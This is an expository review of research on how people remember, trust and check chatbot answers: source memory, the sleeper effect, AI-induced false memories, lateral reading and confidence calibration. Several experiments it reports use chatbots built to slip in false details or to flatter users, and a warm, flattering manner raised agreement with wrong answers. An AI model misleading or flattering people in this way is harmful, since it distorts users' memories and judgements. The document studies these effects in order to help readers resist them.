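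The editing history is fairly hard to fake, since no single author can rewrite it and building up an established account takes time. It is less reliable as evidence of accuracy. A sentence that has survived for years on a busy page has probably been checked by many critical readers, but on an obscure page it may have survived because nobody looked, and hoaxes have lasted for years that way. The number of informed people who have read a sentence and left it alone would be a better guide, but an editing history records only the people who changed something.

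## Memory experiments on where a claim came from

A cue about a source helps only for as long as the reader remembers it. The woman who takes lisinopril might read in a chatbot's answer in March that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys, and notice that the answer has no links. When her back hurts again in June, she may remember the point about kidneys but not where she read it. She then can't use the source to judge how much to trust the claim.

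Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is memory for a fact or event, from source memory, which is memory for where, when or how a person came across it. Source memory is generally harder, as Huang and Shanks (2021) note in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*. It also suffers more when people pay poor attention while learning. A reader who skims an answer while making dinner may later recognise the claim but be unable to say who made it.

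### How people work out where a memory came from

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out the leading theory of source memory, the source monitoring framework, in 1993. It starts from the idea that memories carry no tag naming their source. People have to infer the source from what the memory is like, and *Monitoring what is real* lists the features they can draw on:

- **Context:** where and when something happened.
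- **Sensory detail:** colours, voices, the pitch of a sound.
- **Meaning and emotion:** what it was about and how it felt.
- **Cognitive operations:** traces of the person's own reasoning or imagining at the time.

Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude they heard it on the radio. Memories of people's own ideas tend to contain more traces of mental work (cognitive operations) and less sensory detail, which helps people tell what they thought from what they perceived.

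This inference is hard when two sources leave similar memories. *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment*, which concerns what children learn from credible and noncredible websites, lists similarity, repeated events and the passing of time as causes of confusion. Everyday chatbot use can involve all three. A patient hears a doctor's advice in a particular room, from a person with a distinct face and voice, and even an unfamiliar website has its own logo and colours. A chatbot's answers on kidneys, tax and holiday plans all appear in the same typeface and much the same tone, so the framework predicts that people will have trouble telling one conversation from another, or one chatbot from another.

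When people can't tell from a memory's features where it came from, they consider which source would be plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of someone who decides they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This often works because what a source says usually depends on what kind of source it is, but it could go wrong with a chatbot that can write in any style. A reader who has forgotten that a sober, precise sentence about kidney function came from a chatbot might attribute it to a medical reference book because it sounds like one.

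### The sleeper effect

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published the classic experiment on forgetting a source's credibility in 1951. They had students read articles on questions such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible, and attributed each article either to a source the students trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or to one they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, the articles attributed to trusted sources had changed more opinions. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because students who had read those articles had moved back towards their old opinions, while the others had moved closer to the article's position.

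Psychologists call this delayed rise in the influence of a distrusted message the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students recalled the argument without thinking of who had made it. A 1953 follow-up by Herbert Kelman and Hovland supported this. When they reminded people who the speaker had been, the gap in influence between trusted and distrusted speakers returned.

Other researchers had great difficulty repeating the effect. In 1988, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues reported 16 experiments and a replication of an earlier success, and found the effect reliably when three conditions were met. People had to note the message's important arguments, learn of the reason for doubt after reading the message, and rate the communicator's trustworthiness immediately afterwards. The researchers suggested that people treat the message and the reason for doubt almost as two separate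 communications with opposing effects.

If the reason for doubting a message fades faster than the message itself, the message can gain influence without anyone hearing it again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an article moves a reader 6 points towards its conclusion and a warning about its author moves the reader 6 points back. A month later, the article's effect has shrunk to 4 points and the warning's to 1, so the reader is 3 points closer to the article's conclusion than before reading it.

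*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a later meta-analysis that statistically combined the available experiments, found similar conditions. The increase in persuasion occurred when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong impression at first. It was larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the reason for doubt came after the message. The order probably matters because readers who already distrust a source can discount its arguments as they read, so the arguments never make much of an impression.

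A true sleeper effect seems fairly unlikely when someone types a question into a chatbot, because they know the source before they read the answer. It is more likely when a friend forwards a persuasive paragraph and only later mentions that ChatGPT wrote it. But readers can lose track of a source without any sleeper effect, and the more basic question is whether they store the source in memory at all.

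### Remembering whether a person or an AI wrote something

In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Mannheim with 101 German speakers aged 18 to 50. (The lead author is Luise Metzger, not the Miriam Metzger who studied websites.) Participants imagined looking things up online to prepare for a pub quiz. They read short descriptions of six websites, three with AI-written content, such as ChatGPT, and three with human-written content, such as Wikipedia. The researchers did not mention that the sites fell into two groups.

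Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one of the six sites. Half came from AI sites and half from human ones, and the researchers had picked statements that most people would be unsure about. After an unrelated task, participants took a surprise test. They saw the 84 statements again, mixed with 42 new ones, and either marked each statement as new or said which website it had come from.

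The "Who Said What?" design dates from 1978, and researchers have used it to find out whether people spontaneously sort speakers by gender or age. It relies on people's mistakes about which source made a statement. Suppose the statement that volleyball was invented in Massachusetts came from ChatGPT. A participant who has forgotten the site but remembers that an AI wrote the statement will guess among the three AI sites, and if wrong will name another AI, such as Gemini. A participant who remembers neither will often name a human site, such as Wikipedia. Of the five wrong websites, two are AI sites and three are human ones, so blind guessing would put about 40% of the mistakes in the right category. A much higher share would mean that people had stored the category in memory.

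Counting mistakes is too crude by itself, because "Gemini" could also come from a participant who did not recognise the statement at all and was guessing throughout. Metzger and colleagues therefore used a multinomial processing tree, a model that lays out every route to an answer and gives each fork a probability. For a statement from an AI site, the chance of naming the wrong AI site is

⅔ × [*D*(1 − *c*)*d* + *D*(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)*a* + (1 − *D*)*ba*]

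Here *D* is the chance of truly recognising the statement, *c* is the chance of then remembering the exact website, and *d* is the chance of remembering the category when the website is forgotten. *b* is the chance of guessing that an unrecognised statement is old, and *a* is the chance of guessing an AI site. The first term in the brackets covers people who remember only the category, the second covers those who recognise the statement but guess its category, and the third covers those who guess both that the statement is old and what category it came from. The ⅔ is there because two of the three AI sites are wrong.

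One formula isn't enough to determine five unknowns, but the model has a similar one for every type of answer, including answers to the 42 new statements. Nobody could remember a source for a new statement, so those answers show how people guess. The software then finds the probabilities that best fit all the answers together.

| What participants remembered | AI websites | Human websites |
|---|---|---|
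| The statement (*D*, one estimate for both) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| The exact website, given that they recognised the statement (*c*) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The category, given that they had forgotten the website (*d*) | 0.00 | 0.12 |

With these estimates, about 41% of the wrong websites people named for AI statements would be other AI sites, almost exactly the share expected from blind guessing. If everyone who recognised a statement had also remembered its category, the share would have been about 92%.

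The 0.12 for human sites is reliably above zero, but it is less clear that people remember human authorship better than AI authorship. The standard errors are 0.05 and 0.06, so the difference between 0.12 and 0.00 could easily be chance. Metzger and colleagues also point out that participants barely remembered the individual websites. Participants may have paid no attention to sources at all, in which case the experiment reveals little about whether people treat human and AI sources differently. People have little reason to care who wrote a fact in a pub quiz, and they might well pay more attention to the source of medical advice. Metzger and colleagues plan a follow-up that makes the sources more noticeable.

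### Mistaking a chatbot's ideas for one's own

Remembering where material came from is more confusing for people who work with a chatbot than for people who read websites, because some of the material is their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people in the US and UK eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants came up with five ideas each for half the problems, and had to copy five ideas each from a chatbot for the other half. Each idea was one to three keywords long. Participants then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, sometimes alone and sometimes with the chatbot.

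About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the sentence itself had each been their own or had come with AI support, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the follow-up would be about memory.

| Where the idea came from | Where the sentence came from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
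|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model of the answers. Mixed work was the hardest to remember correctly. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written it up, people did worse than chance, which means they usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own.

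According to the source monitoring framework, this may happen because writing about an idea takes thought, and the traces of that thought later feel like traces of having had the idea. The test may also have contributed, because it showed participants the sentence but not the original keywords. Someone who recognised their own prose had a decent reason to guess that the idea was theirs too, and 58% of participants mentioned using writing style as a clue.

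Zindulka and colleagues reply that style can't fully explain the results, since in other studies people identify AI text only 50–55% of the time, and they did far better here. But a chatbot's sentence is surely easier to tell from one's own than from a stranger's. Their processing-tree model, which separates memory from guessing, suggests that people remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas they recognised, and of 62% of the sentences.

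Participants had little sense of when their memory was failing. For chatbot ideas they had written up themselves, their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was less than one point higher when they were right than when they were wrong. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

These were suggestions for solving problems, so the results may not carry over to facts that someone looks up. If they do, a reader could come to treat a chatbot's false claim as something they have always known. The reader might then find the chatbot's next mistake plausible because it fits that false belief. They might also ask the chatbot the same question again and take its answer as independent support for what they already believed.

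### Forgetting the author and forgetting the reliability

People can remember who made a claim but forget whether that source was reliable, or the reverse. Someone may forget which site said that ibuprofen is harmless but remember that the site was selling it. A person can also remember that the claim came from a chatbot without remembering that the chatbot had just been wrong about two other drugs. Reliability is usually what matters for deciding what to believe, and the source's identity helps mainly as a clue to it.

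The Mannheim experiment and the one by Zindulka and colleagues tested only memory for authorship. Neither gave participants a reason to think one source was more accurate than another, so they can't show how quickly people would forget such a reason. A general impression, such as that something was "a bit dubious", may last after the details are forgotten. Huang and Shanks cite experiments in which vague, incomplete information, such as whether an item had been pleasant, helped people recall its source.

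### Falsehoods that people remember as part of something else

A chatbot can also change what people remember about a different source. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read a news-style article and then assigned them to one of five conditions. Some read an honest or a misleading AI summary of the article, some discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading versions mixed false details with true ones. Participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points, ten real and five false, had appeared in the original article.

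People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. According to the abstract, the summary increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Each condition had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

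Participants had to say what was in the article, so accepting a false point meant attributing to the article something the chatbot had made up. They may have confused the two sources, or they may have remembered that the chatbot mentioned the point and trusted it to describe the article correctly. Participants answered soon after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how long the errors last.

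An earlier experiment, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), tested 200 people again after a week. They watched a video of a crime and then answered questions about it, some of which suggested details that were not in the video. People interviewed by a generative chatbot, which composes its replies as it goes, accepted an average of 36.4% of the five false details, compared with 21.6% after a written survey and 10.8% in a control group. A chatbot with pre-written lines produced about as many false memories as the survey, so the chat format alone doesn't explain the difference. A week later, the number of false memories from the generative chatbot had not fallen.

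In both experiments, the researchers tried to mislead people. A chatbot that makes occasional mistakes would give users fewer false details, but they would have no better way to spot them.

### Knowing the source and believing the claim anyway

People may remember where a claim came from and still be swayed by it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans in total. Most participants read a one-sided article that ChatGPT had written in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. A control group read something harmless instead. The article's byline named either ChatGPT or a human, "Alex Kennedy", and the instructions repeated the name twice in bold to make the source hard to miss. After only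 a one-minute word puzzle, participants rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory.

The article shifted people's views by a similar amount whether they thought a human or ChatGPT had written it. Before the article, some participants read a passage warning that AI systems can reflect human biases and make things up. In both experiments, this warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information had no significant effect on trust or on the article's influence when it appeared after the article.

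The first experiment gives stronger evidence that the warning failed. Its data were nearly six times as likely if the warning had no effect on the article's influence as if it had some effect. The second experiment used a longer warning, and its results leaned towards a small benefit.

The second experiment also tested a debunking, a short note after the article saying that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and describing criticisms of the theory. The debunking reduced the article's influence, but not reliably more than the warning did. When people got both, their views no longer differed reliably from those of the control group. Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warning made readers suspicious but that they didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. The article may also have been persuasive because it was easy to read.

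Since every AI article in these experiments was misleading, the results can't show whether the warning helps people tell good AI answers from bad ones.

Discrediting a source can reduce people's reliance on its false claims when the criticism is specific. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, gave 292 people fictional news stories, each containing a false claim. In one, a health researcher said that a blood pressure drug also treated the symptoms of menopause. Some versions then said that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's maker, some corrected the claim, and some did both. Participants later answered questions that measured how much they relied on the claim, on a scale from 0 to 10.

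| What followed the false claim | Reliance on the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.87 |
| Criticism of the source | 5.17 |
| Correction of the claim | 4.62 |
| Both | 4.17 |
| (Story without the false claim) | 4.11 |

Criticism of the source removed about 62% of the claim's influence, measured against a version of the story without the claim, and a correction removed about 82%. The remaining influence is an example of the continued influence effect, the tendency to keep using a claim after learning that it is wrong. One explanation is that people later recall the claim without the correction, much as they recall a message without its source.

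A second experiment, with 564 people, also tested the effect of criticising the source's record of false and misleading claims. Such criticism reduced reliance from 6.63 to 4.71 when the source was a person and from 6.71 to 5.30 when it was a media outlet.

Criticism may work when it comes straight after a claim and names a particular source, and fail when it comes beforehand and concerns AI in general, but the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. In the first experiment by Ecker and colleagues, the criticism also told readers to disregard the claim, which makes it partly a correction. Their stories were also about invented events, so nobody had an opinion to defend, whereas many Americans have views on taxing the rich.

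### A label shown once or attached to each claim

None of these experiments compared a label that appears once with one attached to every claim, so any conclusion about which works better is an inference. The source monitoring framework suggests labelling each claim, because people infer a claim's source from the details they took in with it. A notice at the start of a conversation is unlikely to be among those details for a claim made twenty minutes later. The notice is also lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email.

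But the Mannheim participants saw the source beside each of the 84 statements and remembered almost nothing about it. Repeating "written by AI" next to each sentence could easily fail in the same way, particularly since readers in some chatbot experiments did not notice an AI label at all. An identical label on every sentence also can't help readers tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

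A label that differs from claim to claim seems more promising. If the chatbot marked its sentence about kidneys as supported by a drug guideline and its sentence about a safe dose as having no source, the reader would have a reason to notice the difference. She might later forget that a chatbot wrote either sentence but still remember that the claim about the dose was doubtful.

Software could also track some sources so that people don't have to remember them. Zindulka and colleagues recommend tools that record which passages came from an AI, and a searchable chat history would do something similar for answers. Reminding people of the speaker restored the effect of credibility in Kelman and Hovland's experiment, so a label that reappears when someone reopens or pastes an old answer may help more than one shown only at first reading.

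## Trials of lateral reading, or checking a source from outside

The idea of lateral reading comes from a 2019 study in which Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared how professional fact-checkers, historians and college students judged websites. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes what the fact-checkers did differently. The fact-checkers began by "taking bearings", opening new browser tabs to search for information about the site and its claims. They also practised click restraint, reading through the search results before choosing one.

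Historians and students rarely left the page. Students typically read vertically, judging a page's reliability by features such as its design, its logo, or an abstract and references. Close reading, which historians do for a living, is less useful on a website because the owner chose everything there. As warranting theory would suggest, the fact-checkers looked outside the page for information that the owner could not easily have manipulated.

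*Measuring what matters*, a study of how to test these skills, uses the website of Friends of Science. The site has a dot-org address, cites scientific studies and lists staff with advanced degrees. The organisation argues that humans are not responsible for climate change, and a quick search shows that it receives money from the fossil fuel industry. Pupils who judged the site without leaving it mostly relied on its "About" page, appearance, content or web address. In lateral reading, pupils instead set these cues aside and find out who is behind the site, who pays for it, and what Wikipedia, news organisations and fact-checkers have written about it.

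Readers who find this information may still misinterpret it. After lessons in lateral reading, some pupils discovered that large companies such as Exxon Mobil funded the site and counted this in its favour. Lateral reading also depends on somebody else having looked into a site, so it works less well for a blog that nobody has written about than for a lobby group with a Wikipedia article.

### What training changes

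Brodsky and colleagues tested lessons in lateral reading with 230 first-year students in a civics course at a US university. Four instructors each taught at least one class that had the lessons and at least one that followed the usual syllabus. Over six class sessions, students learned to look for trusted coverage of a claim, find its original version, investigate its source, and start the search again if they got stuck.

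Before the lessons, only 7% of students searched elsewhere and reached the right verdict on at least one of four problems, even though they got 74% of a media literacy questionnaire right. The table shows how many did both on each problem about two weeks after the last session.

| Problem | Had the lessons | Usual syllabus |
|---|---|---|
| A striking photograph | 28.7% | 1.1% |
| A claim from a campaign or industry group | 14.2% | 1.2% |
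| A science or health story | 24.3% | 0.0% |
| A possible fake news story | 43.7% | 1.1% |

The differences are large, but they partly reflect how the researchers marked the answers. Students explained their verdicts in writing, and full marks required evidence that they had searched. A student who correctly rejected an article about curing cancer with baking soda just by reading it would not have earned full marks. The results therefore show that students learned to search, but they are weaker evidence of how much the verdicts improved. Even students who had the lessons succeeded, on average, on only about one problem in four.

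*Measuring what matters* reports a similar change among the ninth-grade pupils of one biology teacher. The share who tried to investigate the climate website from outside rose from 7% to 61% after five lessons. There was no comparison group, and the teacher had helped design the lessons. The study's purpose was to try out the test questions. (Wineburg and colleagues had tested similar lessons in schools in 2022.)

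People also need a reason to check. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) showed 5,387 UK residents one Facebook-style post each and asked whether its scientific claims were valid. Participants could leave the page and search for as long as they liked. Some first saw a pop-up with tips on lateral reading and click restraint. Others were told that a correct judgement would double their £0.70 fee. In the second of two experiments, all the posts came from sources that most people didn't know.

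| Second experiment | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No tips, no payment | 64.6% |
| Tips only | 66.2% |
| Payment only | 71.2% |
| Tips and payment | 72.9% |

The share of correct judgements was only 1.6 points higher with the tips, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the tips led more people to use the techniques than the payment did, so the payment must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making people think harder. People offered the payment spent a median of 48 seconds on the post, compared with 34 seconds for those who saw only the tips.

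In the first experiment, which included well-known sources, 20% of the people who saw the tips used the techniques when the source was unknown, but only 6.7% did when it was one they generally trusted. Two of the posts covered the same scientific article in similar words, one from BBC News and one from the *Daily Mail*. People correctly judged the BBC post valid 90.7% of the time and the *Daily Mail* post 77.3% of the time, so the source's reputation evidently affected their judgement.

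### What 64 studies add up to

Fendt and colleagues combined 64 controlled studies of training in how to judge sources, with 17,120 participants in total. Training improved performance by an average of 0.42 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 66% of untrained people. In the 14 studies of lateral reading, the average improvement was 0.55 standard deviations. They conclude that lateral reading works considerably better than the three older approaches, which teach people to question authors as historians do, to examine who wrote a document and why, or to compare several documents.

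The evidence for this advantage is weak. The difference between lateral reading and the other three approaches combined was 0.18 standard deviations (*p* = 0.093). If the approaches were equally good, a difference at least that large would turn up about 9% of the time. Fendt and colleagues set their significance threshold at 10%, but the difference would not be statistically significant at the 5% threshold most psychologists use.

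Training improved people's search behaviour by 0.51 standard deviations but their judgements of credibility by only 0.29. This fits the example of the pupils who found the oil money but drew the wrong conclusion. The smaller figure is more relevant to someone deciding what to believe, because that decision depends on judgement.

Results varied widely between studies. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect would probably fall, runs from −0.33 to 1.17 for all types of training combined and from −0.34 to 1.44 for lateral reading. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 13% of those for all training would be below zero. In 41 of the studies the comparison group received some other instruction, so a negative effect there could mean that the other lesson worked better rather than that the training did harm.

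One of the tests Fendt and colleagues ran suggests publication bias, although they consider it unlikely. The test, a z-curve, uses the strength of the significant results to estimate what share of all the analyses run should have been significant. The estimate was 16%, with a plausible range of 6% to 32%, yet 51% of the reported results were significant. A gap like that usually suggests that some nonsignificant results were not published. Another correction reduced the average effect to 0.36, which would still be worthwhile.

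*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) supports a more cautious view. This randomised trial compared two short forms of training with no training in a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One taught people to investigate a news outlet through lateral reading, and the other taught them to search for evidence about a particular claim. Both produced small improvements in telling good information from bad, not all of which were distinguishable from zero. Two weeks later, the trained groups no longer did measurably better than the control group.

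Everyone had improved by the second test, including the control group, which had no training. The results therefore don't show that the training had worn off. The control group may have caught up through practice, or because the first test had made them more careful.

Lateral reading also lowered people's trust in untrustworthy outlets, while searching for the claim raised their trust in trustworthy ones. Both changes went in the right direction, whereas a general rise in suspicion would have lowered trust in trustworthy outlets too.

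### When searching makes things worse

Searching can also strengthen a false belief. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises five experiments by Kevin Aslett and colleagues (2024), in which people judged news articles with or without searching online first. Searching made them 18–22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable results.

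One plausible explanation is that false stories use distinctive phrases. A person who searches for one of these phrases will tend to find other pages that use it, and many of those will repeat the story and look like independent support. The German trial found no sign that its training backfired, perhaps because it taught people how to search as well as telling them to.

The form of a question can also bias a search towards one answer. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) gave each of 261 people a search engine and one of three medical questions: whether melatonin helps with jet lag, whether traction helps with low back pain, or whether antioxidants help with female infertility. Systematic reviews have found that melatonin helps and the other two treatments don't.

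Result snippets containing only a "yes" were about twice as common as those containing only a "no". When people's first click was on one of these, they chose a "yes" 96.9% of the time. They answered the melatonin question correctly 89.4% of the time, compared with 41.7% for antioxidants and 32.6% for traction. A reader checking whether a treatment works could reduce this bias toward "yes" by also searching for evidence that it doesn't.

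### What is left to check when a chatbot answers

The part of lateral reading that judges a text by its source doesn't work for a chatbot's answer. The answer has no source page and usually no author to look up, and researching the company behind the chatbot does little to establish, for example, whether ibuprofen strains the kidneys. Readers can still find the original source of a claim and look for trusted coverage of it, because both steps start from the claim.

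The woman who takes lisinopril can begin by splitting her answer into claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril.
2. Taking ibuprofen with lisinopril for more than a few days can strain the kidneys.
3. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice.

Next she tries to trace each claim. If the chatbot attached a link, she opens it, looks for the sentence that supports the claim, and notes who published the page. If it wrote only that "guidelines advise" something, she searches for the guideline. If the claim has neither a link nor a mention of a source, she looks for independent support. For the first two claims, she could search for the names of the two drugs together and look in the results for a medicine leaflet or a national health service page. Lateral reading becomes useful again here because she can check the reputations of the pages' publishers.

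The third claim needs its own search, because a page confirming that ibuprofen is risky with lisinopril doesn't show that paracetamol is safe for her. The word "usually" also leaves room for exceptions, such as people with liver disease. A pharmacist who knows her history could answer this better than a general web page.

Support from another source is much weaker evidence if both sources could have made the same mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an answer has a 60% chance of being right. A separate, reliable page would support it 90% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. Finding that support gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which raises the probability to about 87%. But if the chatbot took its answer from the page the reader finds, the page would support the answer whether or not it was right. The ratio would be 1, and the probability would stay at 60%.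 Checking with a second chatbot can have the same problem if both chatbots learned from the same text or searched the same pages.

Nobody will check every answer this way. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contained a claim worth checking. A sensible reader would start with the claim that would do the most harm if wrong. For this woman, that is probably the claim about paracetamol, since she is about to act on it.

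### Who checks a chatbot's answer

Many users now have both a chatbot and a search engine open, so they can check an answer in a few clicks. Yazan and colleagues tested what people do in this situation. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a web search. The chatbot was right on three and wrong on three. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy and could use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

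The questions were deliberately tricky. One was which non-primate animals were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants, which many web pages credit as the first and whose later success became more famous.

Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

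The link between trust and checking is hard to interpret because Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something people brought with them but measured it after the task. A participant who checked and caught the chatbot in three mistakes might well have reported less trust for that reason. Checking would then have affected trust, rather than trust affecting how much people checked.

Ordinary web searching did not predict accuracy. This is weaker evidence against searching than it appears, because the researchers chose each wrong answer by looking for the most common misleading answer in search results. Anyone who searched was likely to find pages supporting the chatbot's mistake. Searching would probably help more with everyday questions on which reliable sources agree.

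People who consulted other AI tools more often tended to be more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest using such tools as a check. But individuals were no more accurate on the questions where they used other AI tools more than usual. People who consult several AI tools may simply be better at this sort of task.

When people thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they disagreed with it more, which made them more accurate when it was wrong and less accurate when it was right. Trust had the opposite effect. In Kubsch's terms, suspicion and trust both changed the criterion for believing an answer without making people much better at telling good answers from bad. Familiarity with chatbots and AI was more useful, because it was associated with better accuracy when the chatbot was wrong and no clear loss when it was right.

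The experiment also varied the chatbot's warmth. Half the participants got plain answers, and half got the same answers with emojis, emotional words and an opening "Amazing question!" Warmth did not change how much people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining their decisions.

The estimated effect was almost the same size for right answers as for wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that it was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but it narrowly missed significance for right ones. The results fit a simpler explanation, that a friendly manner makes people more agreeable in general.

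### Teaching people to check, or checking for them

Bink and colleagues tried building lateral reading into a chatbot. In their medical search experiment, one group saw an ordinary list of results. A second group also saw an AI-written summary at the top of the page, which the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. A third group had the same faulty summary and a chatbot that asked them questions and suggested ways to evaluate sources, but would not say whether a treatment worked.

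| What people saw | Correct answers | Opened at least one result |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Results and a wrong AI summary | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| The same, with the coach | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong summary clearly lowered scores. Many search engines now place AI-generated summaries above the results, so a search may not take a reader outside AI-generated text. The coach may have recovered some of the loss, but a nine-point gain between groups of this size could easily be chance. Bink and colleagues describe the coached group as matching the group with plain results, although its score was almost 14 points lower. That difference missed their strict threshold for significance, but this doesn't show that the two groups did equally well.

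The coach seems to have used up the time and patience that people needed for checking. Conversations lasted about three minutes on average, nearly everyone talked to the coach before searching, and most then opened no results. Some participants enjoyed having to think, but others wanted an answer. One told the coach, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

Training people before they use a chatbot avoids this competition for their time. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) ran a two-hour workshop in a French middle school on how chatbots work, why they make mistakes and how to judge their answers. Two days later, pupils aged 13 to 15 solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out important information.

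Among pupils who used one of the incomplete questions, those from the workshop followed up with another question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the rest. They also scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3). But the researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the 76 pupils who attended may have differed in other ways from the 40 who did not.

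The pupils learned to press a chatbot for a better answer, but the workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, so they could still have accepted a confident false answer that addressed the whole question. Puppart and Aru reported in 2025 that a short course on AI did not reduce people's reliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

Another approach is to let an AI do the checking. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge whether news pictures and their captions were real or AI-generated. In each of three sessions over four weeks, participants first judged four items alone, then discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items without help.

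The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. When participants started out wrong, they changed their minds 81% of the time. But the chatbot was unusually accurate because the researchers had already removed the items it misjudged. If it had sometimes made mistakes, the same willingness to be persuaded would have led some people from right answers to wrong ones.

Participants did not learn to spot fakes on their own. On the new items they judged alone at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. On the items they judged at the start of a session, before any help, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could have been chance. If the chatbot had steadily weakened their skill, the decline should have shown up there too. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness after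 using the chatbot explains part of the difference.

The study had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so even the larger fall may have had little to do with AI. Participants may have become bored after a month of judging fake pictures. The results give good reason to doubt that correction by a chatbot teaches people to spot fakes, but weaker reason to think that it makes them worse at it.

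The chatbot's style of help may matter. In an exploratory analysis, people judged fakes more accurately on their own, before getting help, when the chatbot had tended to ask them guiding questions, and less accurately when it had given away the answer at the start. Rani and colleagues tested many styles, so some of these links could be coincidence. They also did not assign the styles at random, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task because it had less to correct.

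## Chatbot experiments on wording, confidence and tone

Most people don't check most of what a chatbot tells them, so they judge its answers largely by the text. The text could be quite informative, because a language model computes how probable the possible answers to a question are, and these probabilities are a fairly good guide to which of its answers are right. But readers normally see the prose without the probabilities.

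### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers'

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches readers. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions to a version of GPT-4o. For multiple choice, they defined the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it picked. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

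They then showed 122 people the answers with the model's default explanations. Each person judged how likely each of 40 answers was to be right. People without training in the exam subjects do little better than chance on such questions, so participants had to rely mostly on the explanations.

To measure calibration, the researchers grouped the estimates into bands and compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right. The calibration error is the average of these differences, so 0 is perfect. To measure discrimination, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. This score ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination.

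| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error: readers | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Discrimination: model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination: readers | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

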